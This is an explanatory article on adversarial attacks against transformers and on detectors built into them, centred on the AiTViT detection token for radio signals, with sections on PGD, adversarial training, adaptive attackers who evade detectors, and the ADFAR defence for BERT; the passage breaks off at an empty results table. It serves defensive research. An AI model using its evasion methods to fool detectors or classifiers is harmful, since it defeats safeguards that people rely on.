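# Built-in adversarial detection in transformers

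## Adversarial examples, transformers and the idea of a built-in detector

A built-in adversarial detector is a learned output inside a neural network that estimates whether the current input is an attack. The network produces this estimate in the same run as its ordinary output, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the topic of a text. Most of these attacks are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, offer several places to put a detector.

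### Adversarial examples and the size limit

The best-known adversarial example starts from a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the photograph's colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so a person still sees the same panda. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

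Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the definition as two conditions. Let $x$ be the original input, $c^*$ its correct class and $\delta$ the change, or perturbation. The attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition means that the network's most probable class is wrong. The right-hand condition caps the size of the change at $\varepsilon$. Without this cap the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

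The subscript $p$ indicates which norm, or measure of size, is used. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255, the usual limit in tests on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms. This is about thirty times the L-infinity limit, but its L2 size is smaller than that of the change spread over the whole image. A model's resistance under one norm therefore does not necessarily imply resistance under the other.

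In *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) work with radio signals, which people don't look at. They limit the perturbation's L2 norm because it determines the power of the added signal, and they treat a perturbation as imperceptible when its power is no higher than that of the background noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so a step of 0.007 moves the sum by more than $1{,}000m$. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation.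 By one measure of dimension, the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class span about 10. A region that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every image, including images of other things, so a small change can move an image into it. The two explanations are compatible, but neither has yet led to a fix.

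### Attacks by gradient, and training against them

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker who can read the weights runs the same machinery the other way, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which to move each number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

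$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. For an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs. That version usually goes by the name fast gradient method.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

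$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls the input back to the size limit whenever a step carries it past. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture remains unproven and concerns only attacks on the loss that the attacker chose to raise, and PGD can look weak if that loss is badly chosen.

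The extra steps make the attack much stronger. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 79.34% without an attack, 39.82% under the one-step method and 4.10% under ten steps of PGD with the same size limit.

The obvious response is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training generates attacked inputs during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

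$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that keep the loss low under that attack. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues, training against PGD, reached more than 89% accuracy on attacked digits but only 46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Robustness has improved slowly since then. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, meaning that a set of strong attacks failed on that share of test images. They point out that this figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may yet be found.

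NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes that it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and takes a lot of computation, because attacks must be generated throughout training. For large models that combine images and text, *T-VSS* (2026) adds two more drawbacks, the need for labelled data and computationally heavy retraining. In the CIFAR-10 case, nearly three in ten attacked images still fool the model, so a system that could at least detect them would still be useful.

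### How a transformer classifies

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. In a text model, each word or word fragment becomes one vector. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the design to images by cutting them into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

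The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest model of that paper. The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the original transformer. From every vector the layer computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, which gives a relevance score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position's output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

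$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that the gradient nearly vanishes. Each layer runs several such operations side by side, then applies a small feed-forward network to every position separately. Both stages add their result to the vector that came in.

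So far there is one vector per patch, and none is an obvious choice for classifying the whole image. The usual solution is the CLS token, an extra learned vector that Dosovitskiy and colleagues place at the front of the sequence. It starts with no image content. Self-attention mixes information from the patches into it layer by layer, and a small output layer, the classification head, turns its final state into class probabilities. They borrowed the idea from the language model BERT, which classifies text the same way, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. That guide also cites evidence that the CLS token is a bottleneck, because other positions and earlier layers hold useful information that its final state lacks.

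Traces of an attack may survive somewhere in the network even when the label is wrong, and a defender could use them to detect the attack. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) does this for adversarial patches, which are small areas of high-contrast noise that an attacker can print and place in a scene. A patch draws attention weights toward itself and corrupts the CLS token, but the vectors for the affected area also have unusual statistics, which the defence uses to locate the patch. The faint perturbations of PGD are harder to detect this way. They spread over the whole input, so there may be no clean region to compare against.

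### What a defender gains from a flag

When a classifier is paired with a detector, an attacked input can have three outcomes. The system may classify it correctly without flagging it, which means the attack failed. It may flag the input, whatever label it assigns. Or it may misclassify the input without flagging it, which is a miss. A benign input either passes or triggers a false alarm, and one that passes can still be misclassified through ordinary classifier error.

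Zhang and colleagues count a defense as successful if the model either labels the adversarial input correctly or flags it, so their miss rate covers only inputs that the model mislabels and fails to flag. The definition is sensible, but a detector that flags every input would have a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate is meaningless without the false alarm rate, which is the share of benign inputs flagged.

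Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that two early designs could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of the harmless images. Given 1,000 inputs, ten of them attacks, a system with those rates would catch seven attacks and flag 396 of the 990 harmless inputs.

The value of a flag depends on what happens after it. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made without gradients, by crude methods such as cropping or blurring an image. Zhang and colleagues consider a military eavesdropper trying to identify the modulation of an enemy's radio signal (the scheme by which it carries data) while the enemy adds a perturbation to prevent this. After a flag, the eavesdropper can skip a futile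 attempt at decoding or try another method of identification. If that method also fails, the enemy has still succeeded in hiding the modulation.

### Separate and built-in detectors

A separate detector is a second model or processing stage used only to tell attacks from benign inputs. Gong and colleagues' design, which Carlini and Wagner examined, trains an independent binary classifier on original images and attacked copies. The protected model needs no changes, but the defender has to train and maintain another component. Zhang and colleagues object that a longer pipeline can add delay, which is a drawback on small radio devices.

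A built-in detector reuses the computation that the classifier performs anyway. Its output can sit in one of three places:

- **An added token.** Zhang and colleagues put a second learned vector beside the CLS token in AiTViT, their vision transformer for radio signals, and read "benign" or "adversarial" from its final state.
- **A head on existing activations.** Wu and colleagues leave a trained vision transformer as it is and feed vectors from its encoder to a single linear layer, which gives the verdict.
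- **An added class.** Grosse and colleagues, in another design that Carlini and Wagner examined, gave a classifier with $N$ classes one more label, which means "this is an attack".

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge.

An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and runs an attack such as PGD against the classifier alone, so any evasion of the detector is accidental. Carlini and Wagner consider catching such attacks the minimum requirement for a detector.

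An attacker with limited knowledge knows which kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters. Such an attacker usually trains a substitute in the same way on similar data, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and tries them on the real system. This often works because adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others.

A fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters and searches for an input that the model mislabels and the detector does not flag. The simplest method is to add a term for the detector to the loss and follow the combined gradient.

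A defender who uses a separate detector might publish the classifier and keep the detector secret. This is mostly impossible with a built-in detector, because anyone who obtains the full model also obtains the detector. If the detector is a head on existing activations, however, the defender could publish the rest of the model without the head.

These levels overlap with more common terms. In a white-box attack the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and grey-box attacks lie in between. These terms can mislead when a detector is involved, because an attacker may have all of the classifier's weights without knowing there is a detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to get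 past all ten of the detectors they tested.

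## A detection token inside a vision transformer

AiTViT identifies the modulation of a radio signal and, in the same run, predicts whether someone has tampered with the signal. Zhang and colleagues published it in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in September 2025. The network is small, so it is fairly easy to follow a signal through it and see where its two tasks conflict.

### Radio modulation and the reason to disguise it

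A radio transmitter sends data by varying a wave's strength, frequency or phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). The modulation is the rule that turns data into these variations. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) switches between two opposite phases, one for 0 and one for 1. QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of strength and phase, so each carries four bits. A receiver that applies the wrong rule cannot recover the data.

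Automatic modulation classification identifies how a signal was modulated from the received signal alone. Its civilian uses include monitoring the radio spectrum, spotting unusual transmissions and identifying transmitters (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, presents ATARD, an earlier defence from the same group that first appeared in a journal in 2023.

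In the military scenario behind both designs, the attacker is the sender, who perturbs the transmission to mislead an eavesdropper. The perturbation takes power, and extra power makes a transmission harder to hide. An imperfect defence can therefore be useful if it forces the sender to use a stronger perturbation.

Radio engineers compare the strengths of the signal, noise and perturbation as power ratios, expressed in decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by that of the background noise, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by that of the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal has ten times the power of the noise. A perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB is as strong as the noise, so it has a tenth of the signal's power. At a PNR of −10 dB, it has a hundredth of the signal's power.

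A receiver records a signal as two series of numbers. The in-phase values (I) measure the wave against a reference wave, and the quadrature values (Q) measure it against the same reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Together they give the signal's strength and phase at each moment. The main dataset for AiTViT, RML2016.10a, contains 220,000 recordings, each with 128 I and 128 Q values. The recordings cover 11 types of modulation at 20 noise levels, from an SNR of −20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the signal's power, to 18 dB, where the signal has about 63 times the noise's power.

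### From the signal to the two outputs

AiTViT treats a recording as an image with two rows, one for I and one for Q, and 128 columns. A convolutional layer slides a window along the columns. At each stop it computes 128 different weighted sums of the values in the window, which gives one patch vector of length 128. If the window is $N_k$ columns wide and moves $N_s$ columns at a time, the number of patches is

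$$N_0 = \frac{128 - N_k}{N_s} + 1 .$$

Zhang and colleagues give neither number for AiTViT. The larger of the two transformers in the ATARD paper has the same width and number of layers as AiTViT, and its window is 32 columns wide. With that window, AiTViT would have 4 patches if the windows did not overlap and 97 if the window moved one column at a time. The evidence about attention discussed later depends on how finely the network divides the signal.

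The ATARD transformer has 801,675 parameters, less than a hundredth of the 86 million in a base-size vision transformer for photographs. Its other components account for all of the published count, which leaves no parameters for the learned position vectors that image transformers add to their patches. The description of AiTViT does not mention any such vectors either.

The network puts the CLS token and the adversarial indicator (AdvI) token, each a vector of length 128, in front of the patch vectors, making the sequence $N_0+2$ vectors long. Four standard encoder layers process the sequence without changing its shape. The network then keeps only the final states of the two tokens.

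A single output layer turns the CLS token's state into probabilities for the 11 modulations. The AdvI token's state goes through two layers. The first reduces it from 128 numbers to 32 and applies GELU, a smooth function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. Without such a function, the two layers would be equivalent to one linear layer. The second layer produces a "benign" score and an "adversarial" score, and the signal gets the label with the larger score. This is equivalent to flagging a signal when the estimated probability of an attack exceeds one half. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could raise that threshold, but would miss more attacks.

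The detection token has 128 parameters and its two output layers have a combined 4,194, so they add about half a percent to the parameter count of a network the size of the ATARD transformer.

### How attention connects the two tokens

For the AdvI token, which the subscript $A$ marks, one attention operation computes

$$a_{Aj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_A \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_A = \sum_j a_{Aj}\, v_j ,$$

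where $j$ runs over all the patches, the CLS token and the AdvI token itself. The query $q_A$ determines what the token picks up. Since the softmax weights are never exactly zero, some information from every patch reaches the AdvI token in every layer.

The CLS token does the same with its own query, and its sum includes the term $a_{CA}v_A$ from the AdvI token. In the first layer, this term carries almost no information about the signal, because the AdvI token starts as the same learned vector for every input. By the second layer, the AdvI token has gathered information from the patches. From then on, evidence of an attack can pass from it to the CLS token and the patches and affect the classification.

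The AdvI token can also affect classification indirectly. All positions in a layer share the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Training for detection adjusts those matrices, which changes how the CLS token attends to the patches even if the CLS token gives little weight to the AdvI token. A simple experiment could separate the two effects by training the network as usual, then blocking the CLS token and the patches from attending to the AdvI token and measuring how much the classification changes. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

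Fu and colleagues had found that the attention maps of clean and attacked inputs differ only slightly in the deeper layers of vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the token, hoping that its own training signal will make the network learn to tell the two kinds of attention pattern apart.

### An earlier second token

Vision transformers with a second trained token already existed. DeiT, which Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) presented in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, has a distillation token. Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In DeiT the CLS token learns to predict the correct label $y$, and the distillation token learns to predict the label $y_t$ that the teacher chooses. The two tasks have equal weight:

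$$\tfrac12 L(\text{CLS output},\, y) + \tfrac12 L(\text{distillation output},\, y_t).$$

Touvron and colleagues compared the two tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The learned starting vectors had a similarity of 0.06. By the last layer, the similarity had risen to 0.93, which makes sense because the teacher's label is usually correct, so the two tokens were trained to predict nearly the same labels.

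They also ran two comparisons that would be just as useful for a detection token. In one, they gave the network two CLS tokens and trained both on the correct label. The tokens converged to almost the same vector, with a similarity of 0.999, and accuracy did not improve. A second token therefore needs a different target to add anything. In the other, they trained the student on the teacher's labels without an extra token. This alone raised the base model's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.8% to 83.0%, so much of the benefit came from the labels rather than the token.

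In principle, the AdvI token passes the first of these tests, because detecting an attack on a signal is a different task from identifying its modulation. The token is therefore unlikely to become a copy of the CLS token, although Zhang and colleagues do not report how similar the two become. The second comparison is missing for AiTViT.

### How the network learns both tasks

Training starts from a network that has already learned to classify benign signals. Most defences lower accuracy on benign inputs, and Zhang and colleagues hoped this starting point would limit the loss.

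The main phase then repeats the same steps for each small batch of signals. For every benign signal $x$, PGD creates an attacked copy $x^{adv}$. Both go through the network, which produces a classification $f^1$ from the CLS token and a detection verdict $f^2$ from the AdvI token. The loss for classification is

$$loss_1 = L\big(f^1(x), y\big) + L\big(f^1(x^{adv}), y\big),$$

and the loss for detection is

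$$loss_2 = L\big(f^2(x), \text{benign}\big) + L\big(f^2(x^{adv}), \text{adversarial}\big).$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The first formula is ordinary adversarial training, since the attacked copy keeps its correct modulation label. The second trains the detector. A weighted sum combines them, and its gradient updates all the weights at once:

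$$loss = \beta\, loss_1 + (1-\beta)\, loss_2, \qquad \beta = 0.1 .$$

Detection therefore gets nine times the weight of classification. Part of this offsets a difference in scale between the two losses. A network that guessed at random would have a cross-entropy of about 2.40 on 11 classes and 0.69 on two. After weighting, these become 0.24 and 0.62, so detection would still supply more than two thirds of the total. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weight to focus training on detection. They do not report results for other values of $\beta$, so it is unclear how much this choice lowers classification accuracy, or whether a more even split would detect nearly as well.

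The detection loss uses the label "adversarial" for every attacked copy, including copies that the network still classifies correctly. The token therefore learns to recognise perturbed signals, a broader category than signals that fool the classifier. Each benign signal comes with one attacked copy, so half of the training inputs are attacks. Where real attacks are rare, a threshold of one half may produce too many false alarms.

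### What "adaptive" means in the training method

Zhang and colleagues call their method of generating training attacks adaptive, meaning that the size of the perturbation increases with the SNR, so clean signals get larger perturbations than noisy ones. The term does not refer to adaptive attackers.

This is a stronger adjustment than it may seem. The received power is the sum of the signal's power and the noise's, so the noise accounts for a share of $1/(\mathrm{SNR}+1)$ of it, with SNR as a plain ratio. A perturbation with a given PNR therefore has length

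$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}\cdot\|x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}} .$$

For recordings with equal total power, a fixed PNR means a smaller perturbation as the SNR rises. In training, the perturbation grows with the SNR instead, so its PNR must rise steeply from the noisiest recordings to the cleanest. The published description omits the perturbation sizes, the number of PGD steps and the learning rate. The ATARD paper used three PGD steps in training.

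A more important gap concerns the target of the training attacks. PGD follows the gradient of some loss, and Zhang and colleagues say only that it moves a sample in the direction that maximises the model's prediction error. One reading is that the attack raises only the classification loss. The AdvI token would then learn from attacks that made no attempt to avoid it, and it could come to rely on traces that an informed attacker can easily remove. The other reading is that the attack solves

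$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[L\big(f^1(x+\delta),y\big) + L\big(f^2(x+\delta),\text{adversarial}\big)\Big],$$

which looks for perturbations that the network both misclassifies and considers benign. That would amount to adversarial training for the detector as well as for the classifier. The test attacks do include a term for the detector, but the training algorithm refers only to "adaptive PGD generation methods". Anyone who tried to reproduce AiTViT would have to choose between two quite different defences.

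### One network, two opposite demands

The classification loss trains the model to give the same output for the perturbed input $x+\delta$ as for $x$, while the detection loss trains it to give different outputs for the two.

It helps to put this in terms of slopes. Let $m(x)$ be the classifier's margin, meaning its score for the correct modulation minus its highest score for any other. If the slope of $m$ stays below $m(x)/\varepsilon$ everywhere within the size limit, no permitted perturbation can change the label. A flat function is a safe one. Let $s(x)$ be the detector's "adversarial" score minus its "benign" score. It should be negative for $x$ and positive for $x+\delta$, although the two inputs are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Somewhere between them, its slope must be at least

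$$\frac{s(x+\delta)-s(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The detector has to be steeper when the perturbation is smaller. The joint loss therefore requires one output to barely change and the detector's output to change sharply over the same short distance.

This is not a contradiction, because the outputs come from different vectors. Even a single vector of 128 numbers could hold both kinds of information, with some directions for the modulation and others for the perturbation. Each output layer would then use the directions it needs. The earlier layers pose the difficulty, because both tokens draw on the same patch vectors and the same matrices process every position. For the AdvI token to detect the perturbation, the early layers have to let it through, and later layers then have to keep it from affecting the CLS token.

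Most work on robustness has tried to make the classification loss flatter, meaning less sensitive to small changes in the input. In the ATARD paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their earlier defence to this flatness. They measured the average length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input over 1,000 test signals and found 0.066 for a normally trained network, 0.039 after adversarial training and 0.015 for ATARD. These gradients concern only classification, so they do not rule out a steep detector in the same network, but they show what the classification half of AiTViT's loss encourages.

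Another design with extra tokens goes further in this direction. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, left the weights of a trained vision transformer unchanged and learned only a few additional tokens, usually ten. With $r$ for the tokens and $f$ for the features that the transformer extracts, they maximised

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x^{adv}]),\,f(x)\big).$$

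The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of attacked images back to those of the clean originals. For the base-size version of the image model DINOv2, attacks had reduced the similarity between attacked and clean features to 0.05, and the tokens restored it to 0.92. Accuracy under a PGD attack on classification rose from zero to 50%. A detector that worked from those repaired features would have much less to go on, although a similarity of 0.92 still leaves a difference that it might use. (The attackers in these tests had the model's weights but did not know about the tokens, so the accuracy figure says little about an informed attacker.)

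Pulfer and colleagues also found that attacks change a transformer's internal activations in a way that a detector might exploit. Large transformers contain a few activations that are far bigger than the rest. Attacks sharply reduced these activations in DINOv2 and another image model, OpenCLIP, but seemed to increase them in a third, DeiT-III. In DINOv2, the robustness tokens brought them back to normal levels.

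AiTViT also has little capacity to spare. In the ATARD paper, after adversarial training, the transformer with 801,675 parameters classified 63.1% of signals correctly under PGD at a PNR of −10 dB, while a version with 230,699 parameters classified only 50.8% correctly. If robust classification alone can use up a small network's capacity, adding a second task to the same layers may well weaken the first. The low value of $\beta$ suggests which task would suffer, and under stronger perturbations Zhang and colleagues attribute most of AiTViT's protection to detection.

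Sharing could also help the network classify attacked signals. Information about an attack could, for example, lead the network to give less weight to the patches that carry most of the perturbation. The CLS token can get this information from the AdvI token starting in the second layer. One could find out which effect is larger by training the same network with and without the detection loss and comparing how well it classifies attacked signals that it does not flag. Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

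A defender could also avoid the conflict by keeping the classifier's weights fixed and letting the AdvI token attend to the other positions without letting them attend to it. The classification would then remain exactly the same, but the detector would depend on whatever traces the existing layers preserved.

### What the attention maps show

Zhang and colleagues argue that the AdvI token changes the network's attention so that it highlights suspicious parts of the signal. To support this, they compared AiTViT with a standard vision transformer that had been trained adversarially. They attacked each network with PGD, using signals with an SNR of 10 dB and perturbations with a PNR of 0 dB. They then extracted the attention weights between the special tokens and the patches, stretched them to cover the original I and Q values, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They counted the values with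 a weight of at least 0.5.

Over 1,000 attacks, the standard network averaged 165.48 such values out of 256 (about 65%), and AiTViT averaged 38.21 (about 15%). This large difference supports the claim that AiTViT's attention is more concentrated for attacked signals. The further claim that the network is concentrating on signs of the attack needs more evidence.

The main problem is that the comparison included only attacked signals. If AiTViT's attention is just as concentrated on benign signals, the concentration has nothing to do with detecting attacks. Running the same count on the benign originals would have settled this. The paper also describes the highlighted parts as anomalous in some places and, in others, as the phase, amplitude and frequency features that matter most for analysing the signal. Those features would help classification whether or not there was an attack. An overlap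 between the highlighted values and the places where the perturbation is strongest would be evidence that the highlighted parts are anomalous, but the paper does not measure it.

Because of the rescaling, a single very high weight can push all the others below 0.5, so the count reflects the shape of the distribution, not the amount of attention that any region gets. Stretching a limited number of patch weights over 256 values also makes the map look more detailed than it is. With four patches, for example, each would cover a quarter of the recording. The two networks also received different inputs, since each attack was tailored to its target.

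In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large vision transformers use some patches in uninformative background areas for internal computation. These patches acquire unusually large vectors and appear as bright spots in attention maps. Adding a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, gave the network somewhere else to do this computation and made the attention maps smoother. Registers have no task of their own, such as detection.

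Later work mostly supports the finding. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers clear the stray spots from DINOv2's attention maps. *ViT-5* (2026) presents an updated vision transformer with four registers and reports that they help the CLS token attend to meaningful regions. Some of the change in AiTViT's attention may therefore come from having one more token, whatever its training target.

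How much is hard to say, because AiTViT is far smaller than the networks in those experiments. Darcet and colleagues linked the stray spots to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches with unusually large vectors in several smaller ones, though not in all. The closest parallel may be *AGNFormer I* (2026), a transformer that reconstructs the light spectra of active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies. Like a radio recording, a spectrum is a one-dimensional series of measurements. *AGNFormer I* was tested with different numbers of registers, including none, and performed best with exactly one. If a blank token can improve results on data of this kind, it might account for part of AiTViT's performance as well as its attention maps. Replacing AiTViT's AdvI token with a blank one would test both possibilities.

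Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to what a network uses. In the formula above, a patch contributes its weight times its value vector, so a high weight on a short vector adds little. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reviews evidence that language models direct excessive attention to a few "attention sinks", and that very large activations in vision transformers can act as constant biases in the attention layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in attention maps at patches whose final vectors were ordinary. A peak on AiTViT's map may therefore mark a sign of tampering, a useful feature of the modulation, or a spot the network routinely attends to.

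### Whether the token is better than a plain detection head

The simplest alternative to the AdvI token is to leave it out and attach the same two detection layers to the final state of the CLS token. The loss, the training attacks and nearly all the parameters could stay the same, so any difference in performance would show what the separate token contributes. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison or any other ablation (a test that removes one component of a design to see how much it matters).

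The main comparison doesn't show whether the detection token itself helps. AiTViT has an extra token and a detection loss that the adversarially trained transformer lacks, and its score counts either a flag or a correct label as a success. Any of these differences could explain a better score. DeiT shows that a new training target can bring much of the benefit without a new token.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of DINOv2 with and without its registers. For the base-size model, accuracy was 85.07% using the CLS token and the average of the patches, and 84.92% with the registers added. The registers seemed to hold little information that the other outputs lacked. However, as the researchers note, registers are not trained to store anything specific, while the AdvI token has its own loss. A separate token also has its own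 query in every layer, so it can gather signs of an attack without using the CLS token's query. This is the best argument for the design, and it is plausible, but it is not yet backed by evidence.

Existing attention can carry a detection signal without any new token, at least for some attacks. *DetectViT* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training and activates later. It compares the attention heads within a layer, which are attention operations that run in parallel, and flags an input when they differ in unusual ways. For three attacks that use a visible patch as the trigger, a single measure of these differences gave nearly perfect detection. The signal tended to peak in the deeper layers. These triggers are confined to one area, so the result may not carry over to PGD. But it makes the missing comparison more important, because it shows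 that a detector can be a serious competitor using only what the network already computes.

### How new the design is, and what has followed

Zhang and colleagues describe AiTViT as the first vision transformer to use an AdvI token against adversarial attacks, and that narrow claim may well be right. They also say that no one had explored the approach even outside radio. Earlier work matters more for this broader claim.

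Most parts of AiTViT had appeared in earlier work. DeiT had a second token with its own training target in 2020. ADFAR, a 2021 defence for the text model BERT, trained a detector inside the model it protects. In March 2025, Pulfer and colleagues published a defence that adds extra tokens to vision transformers, but to improve robustness, not to detect attacks. The AiTViT group's own earlier work had combined adversarial training with detection at run time. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), which first appeared in a journal in 2022, combined adversarial training and label smoothing with neural rejection, in which a separate classifier examines the network's last layer of features and rejects suspicious inputs. AiTViT adds a token whose only task is to indicate an attack, trained together with the classifier in one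 network.

A limited search of preprints up to November 2026 found no later design that uses the AdvI token, though it could have missed one. *STRAP-ViT*, a related work, locates adversarial patches by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and then applies random transformations to the affected vectors. It does not train a detection token.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a separate transformer to clean radio signals before another network classifies them. The transformer learns to reconstruct clean signals and needs no examples of attacks. It improved accuracy by at least 39.72% relative to adversarial training when the perturbations were strong and came from types of attack that adversarial training had not covered. Separating cleaning from classification avoids the conflict in AiTViT's joint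 loss, but it requires a second network, which AiTViT was meant to do without.

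## Detection heads and probes that read existing activations

A transformer computes a vector for every position in every layer, so a detector can work without a token of its own. It needs only a detection head, a small output layer that takes some of these vectors and returns a score. The simplest head is linear. From a vector $h(x)$ it computes

$$s(x) = w^{\top}h(x) + b ,$$

and the system flags the input when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The weights $w$ define one direction in the space of activations, and the head works only if attacked inputs tend to lie further along that direction than benign ones.

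In joint training, which AiTViT also uses, the detection loss adjusts the whole model along with the head, and this may change the model's ordinary answers. A defender can instead keep the model's weights fixed and train only the head, which is then called a probe. Retraining or removing a probe doesn't affect the model's answers, but the probe can use only the differences between clean and adversarial inputs that the model already represents.

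### Joint training: two heads on BERT

ADFAR, a 2021 defence for BERT, uses joint training against word substitution, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so attackers instead limit the share of words they change and check that the new sentence stays close to the original in meaning (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*).

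Two softmax heads take the final state of BERT's CLS token as input. One classifies the sentence, and the other labels it normal or attacked. Training minimises the sum of the two losses and updates all of BERT's weights. The attacked training sentences come from TextFooler, a widely used substitution attack.

ADFAR randomly replaces some of the words in a flagged sentence with synonyms, favouring common words over rare ones, and classifies the result rather than rejecting the sentence. A substitution attack depends on an exact choice of words, so random rewording often undoes it.

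The developers tested ADFAR on two collections of film reviews, MR and SST-2, where the task is to tell positive from negative. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Attack | BERT alone, MR | BERT alone, SST-2 | ADFAR, MR | ADFAR, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
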